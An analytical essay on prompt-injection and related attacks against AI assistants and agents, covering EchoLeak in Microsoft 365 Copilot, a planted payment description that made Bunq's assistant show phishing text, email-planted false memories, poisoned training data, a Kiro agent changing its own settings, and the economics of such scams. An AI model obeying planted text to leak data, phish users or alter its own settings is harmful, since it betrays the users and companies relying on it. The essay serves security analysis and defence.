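The best-known flaw in a widely used product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (2025) explains that the attacker needed no account at the company and that the employee did nothing beyond using Copilot as usual. The attacker sent the employee an email. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot retrieved that email along with genuine documents, and the email's text could make Copilot send private information to the attacker's server. The attack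 got past Copilot's injection classifier, its filter for outside links and its restrictions on what the browser could load.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, put earlier chats, documents and shared files at risk and received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The security company Aim Security found it and told Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public in June.

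Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The subtitle of *EchoLeak* calls it a "real-world" exploit, but the term refers to the product, not to victims. Security vendors have an interest in reporting victims and Microsoft has an interest in reporting none, but Microsoft also has the server records that outsiders lack. Its statement is the best evidence available about whether EchoLeak was exploited, though nobody outside the company can check it.

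Willison counts EchoLeak as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and similar flaws have been found since its repair. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* discloses another flaw, also fixed on the servers, that could have let an outsider obtain information from Copilot. In August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger set out to publish one report a day on such flaws. By mid-month he had covered ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and several other tools, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025). His pace suggests that such flaws are not rare.

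Consumer products have such flaws too. A bank's customers might ask its assistant to list their recent payments, and anyone who sends them money can write a payment's description. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) sent a transfer of two cents with text planted in that field. The text could make the assistant of Bunq, a bank with over 20 million customers, show a convincing phishing message. Hired testers found this flaw too, and their company published the case to advertise its services.

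### The disclosures of July 2026

The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) collects four findings from a single month.

| Finding | What was at risk | Type of problem | What was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another browser extension could fake a user's click and start tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome | The user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | Confused deputy, without planted text | Nothing yet: the finders told Anthropic in May and said the flaw still worked eight releases later |
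| One email could plant a false memory in a personal agent | The agent's later sessions | Prompt poisoning by way of an injection | The article mentions no fix |
| Ten bad training examples made an open model write insecure code | Software written with that model | Data poisoning | Nothing to patch; users can only avoid the altered model |
| Of 2,517 connectors for ChatGPT and Claude, 931 changed within six weeks | Data in the connected services | Approved tools that change later | The article mentions no fix |

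The Next Web names no victims in any of the four cases. The email attack worked more than half the time, but the researchers tested it on an inbox they had connected for the purpose. It is the only one of the four that depends on a stranger's text in the prompt, so only one of the headline's four broken agents is a case of prompt injection.

Companies can also disclose a flaw long after fixing it. Hyrax (2026) reports that Amazon fixed a flaw in its programming agent Kiro on 3 April and published the advisory on 22 July. After a user approved opening a web address, the agent could change its own settings and run an attacker's program. A cluster of disclosures in July is therefore weak evidence of how many attacks took place that month.

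### Why attackers may have held back

Those who think the danger is mostly confined to research can explain why there are so few victims. Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. An attacker who can get a password from an employee doesn't need to get it from the employee's AI assistant. The best-documented deliberate uses are also commercial rather than criminal: the promotional links that Microsoft found from 31 companies, and the paid articles that Tang and colleagues traced. The harm is spread thinly across customers who buy a slightly worse product and competitors who lose a sale, and few of them will ever learn of it.

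Google, however, expects both the number and the quality of attacks to grow, because capable agents are more valuable targets and attackers can use agents of their own to cut costs. Ariel Fogel argues in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a series of real actions. Fogel contributes to OWASP but works for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

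The two views can be put in one formula. If *n* agents read a planted text, a share *s* of them obey, each success earns the attacker *v*, and the attack costs *c*, it pays when

*n* × *s* × *v* > *c*.

We can set *c* to $150, the monthly price of the cheapest advertised tools, and *s* to either 3% or 0.21%. These percentages are close to the rates at which GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra failed against OpenAI's own attacker. The crude texts on the web would probably succeed less often than that attacker.

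| Gain per success | Agents needed at a 3% success rate | Agents needed at 0.21% |
|---|---|---|
| $3 (Zscaler's fake licence) | about 1,700 | about 23,800 |
| $5,000 (Forcepoint's PayPal request) | 1 | 15 |

Each of those agents must be able to pay without asking anyone. As long as few people allow that, the $3 scam is a poor business even against a weak model. But raising the amount from $3 to $5,000 multiplies the gain from each successful scam by nearly 1,700, while the better model cuts the success rate only to a fourteenth. If users let agents spend larger sums, scams can therefore become more profitable despite better training. The low level of crime in early 2026 is weak evidence about a year when many more agents can spend money.

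### Which records would decide the matter

The companies that run assistants hold the most useful figures. They could publish how many planted instructions their agents encountered in a month, how many the agents followed, and how many of those led to a payment, a leak or a deleted file. They would need separate counts for agents that only read and agents that can act. If attempts rose but agents still followed almost none, the danger would still be mostly potential. If successful attacks grew fastest among agents with access to money or mail, Google's forecast would be coming true.

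The Zscaler case does not show whether anyone paid for the $3 licence by card or whether an agent made the payment. Payment companies could check both. They could also mark disputed payments that an agent initiated. Victims might not dispute small thefts, so the companies would also need to look for many identical payments to one new seller.

Without waiting for either, researchers could send decoy agents across the web with fake passwords and payment details. If a planted text extracted a decoy password, that would show the manipulation had worked, and a later login with that password would show that someone had collected it and tried to use it. To learn what a phrase search misses, researchers could have a model read a random sample of pages in full and have people check whatever it flags.

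Incident reports would need to include the text the agent received, because without it an investigator cannot tell an attack from an agent's own mistake. A deleted database looks the same whether a hidden sentence prompted the deletion or the agent misread its task. Mistakes are common, and Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved.
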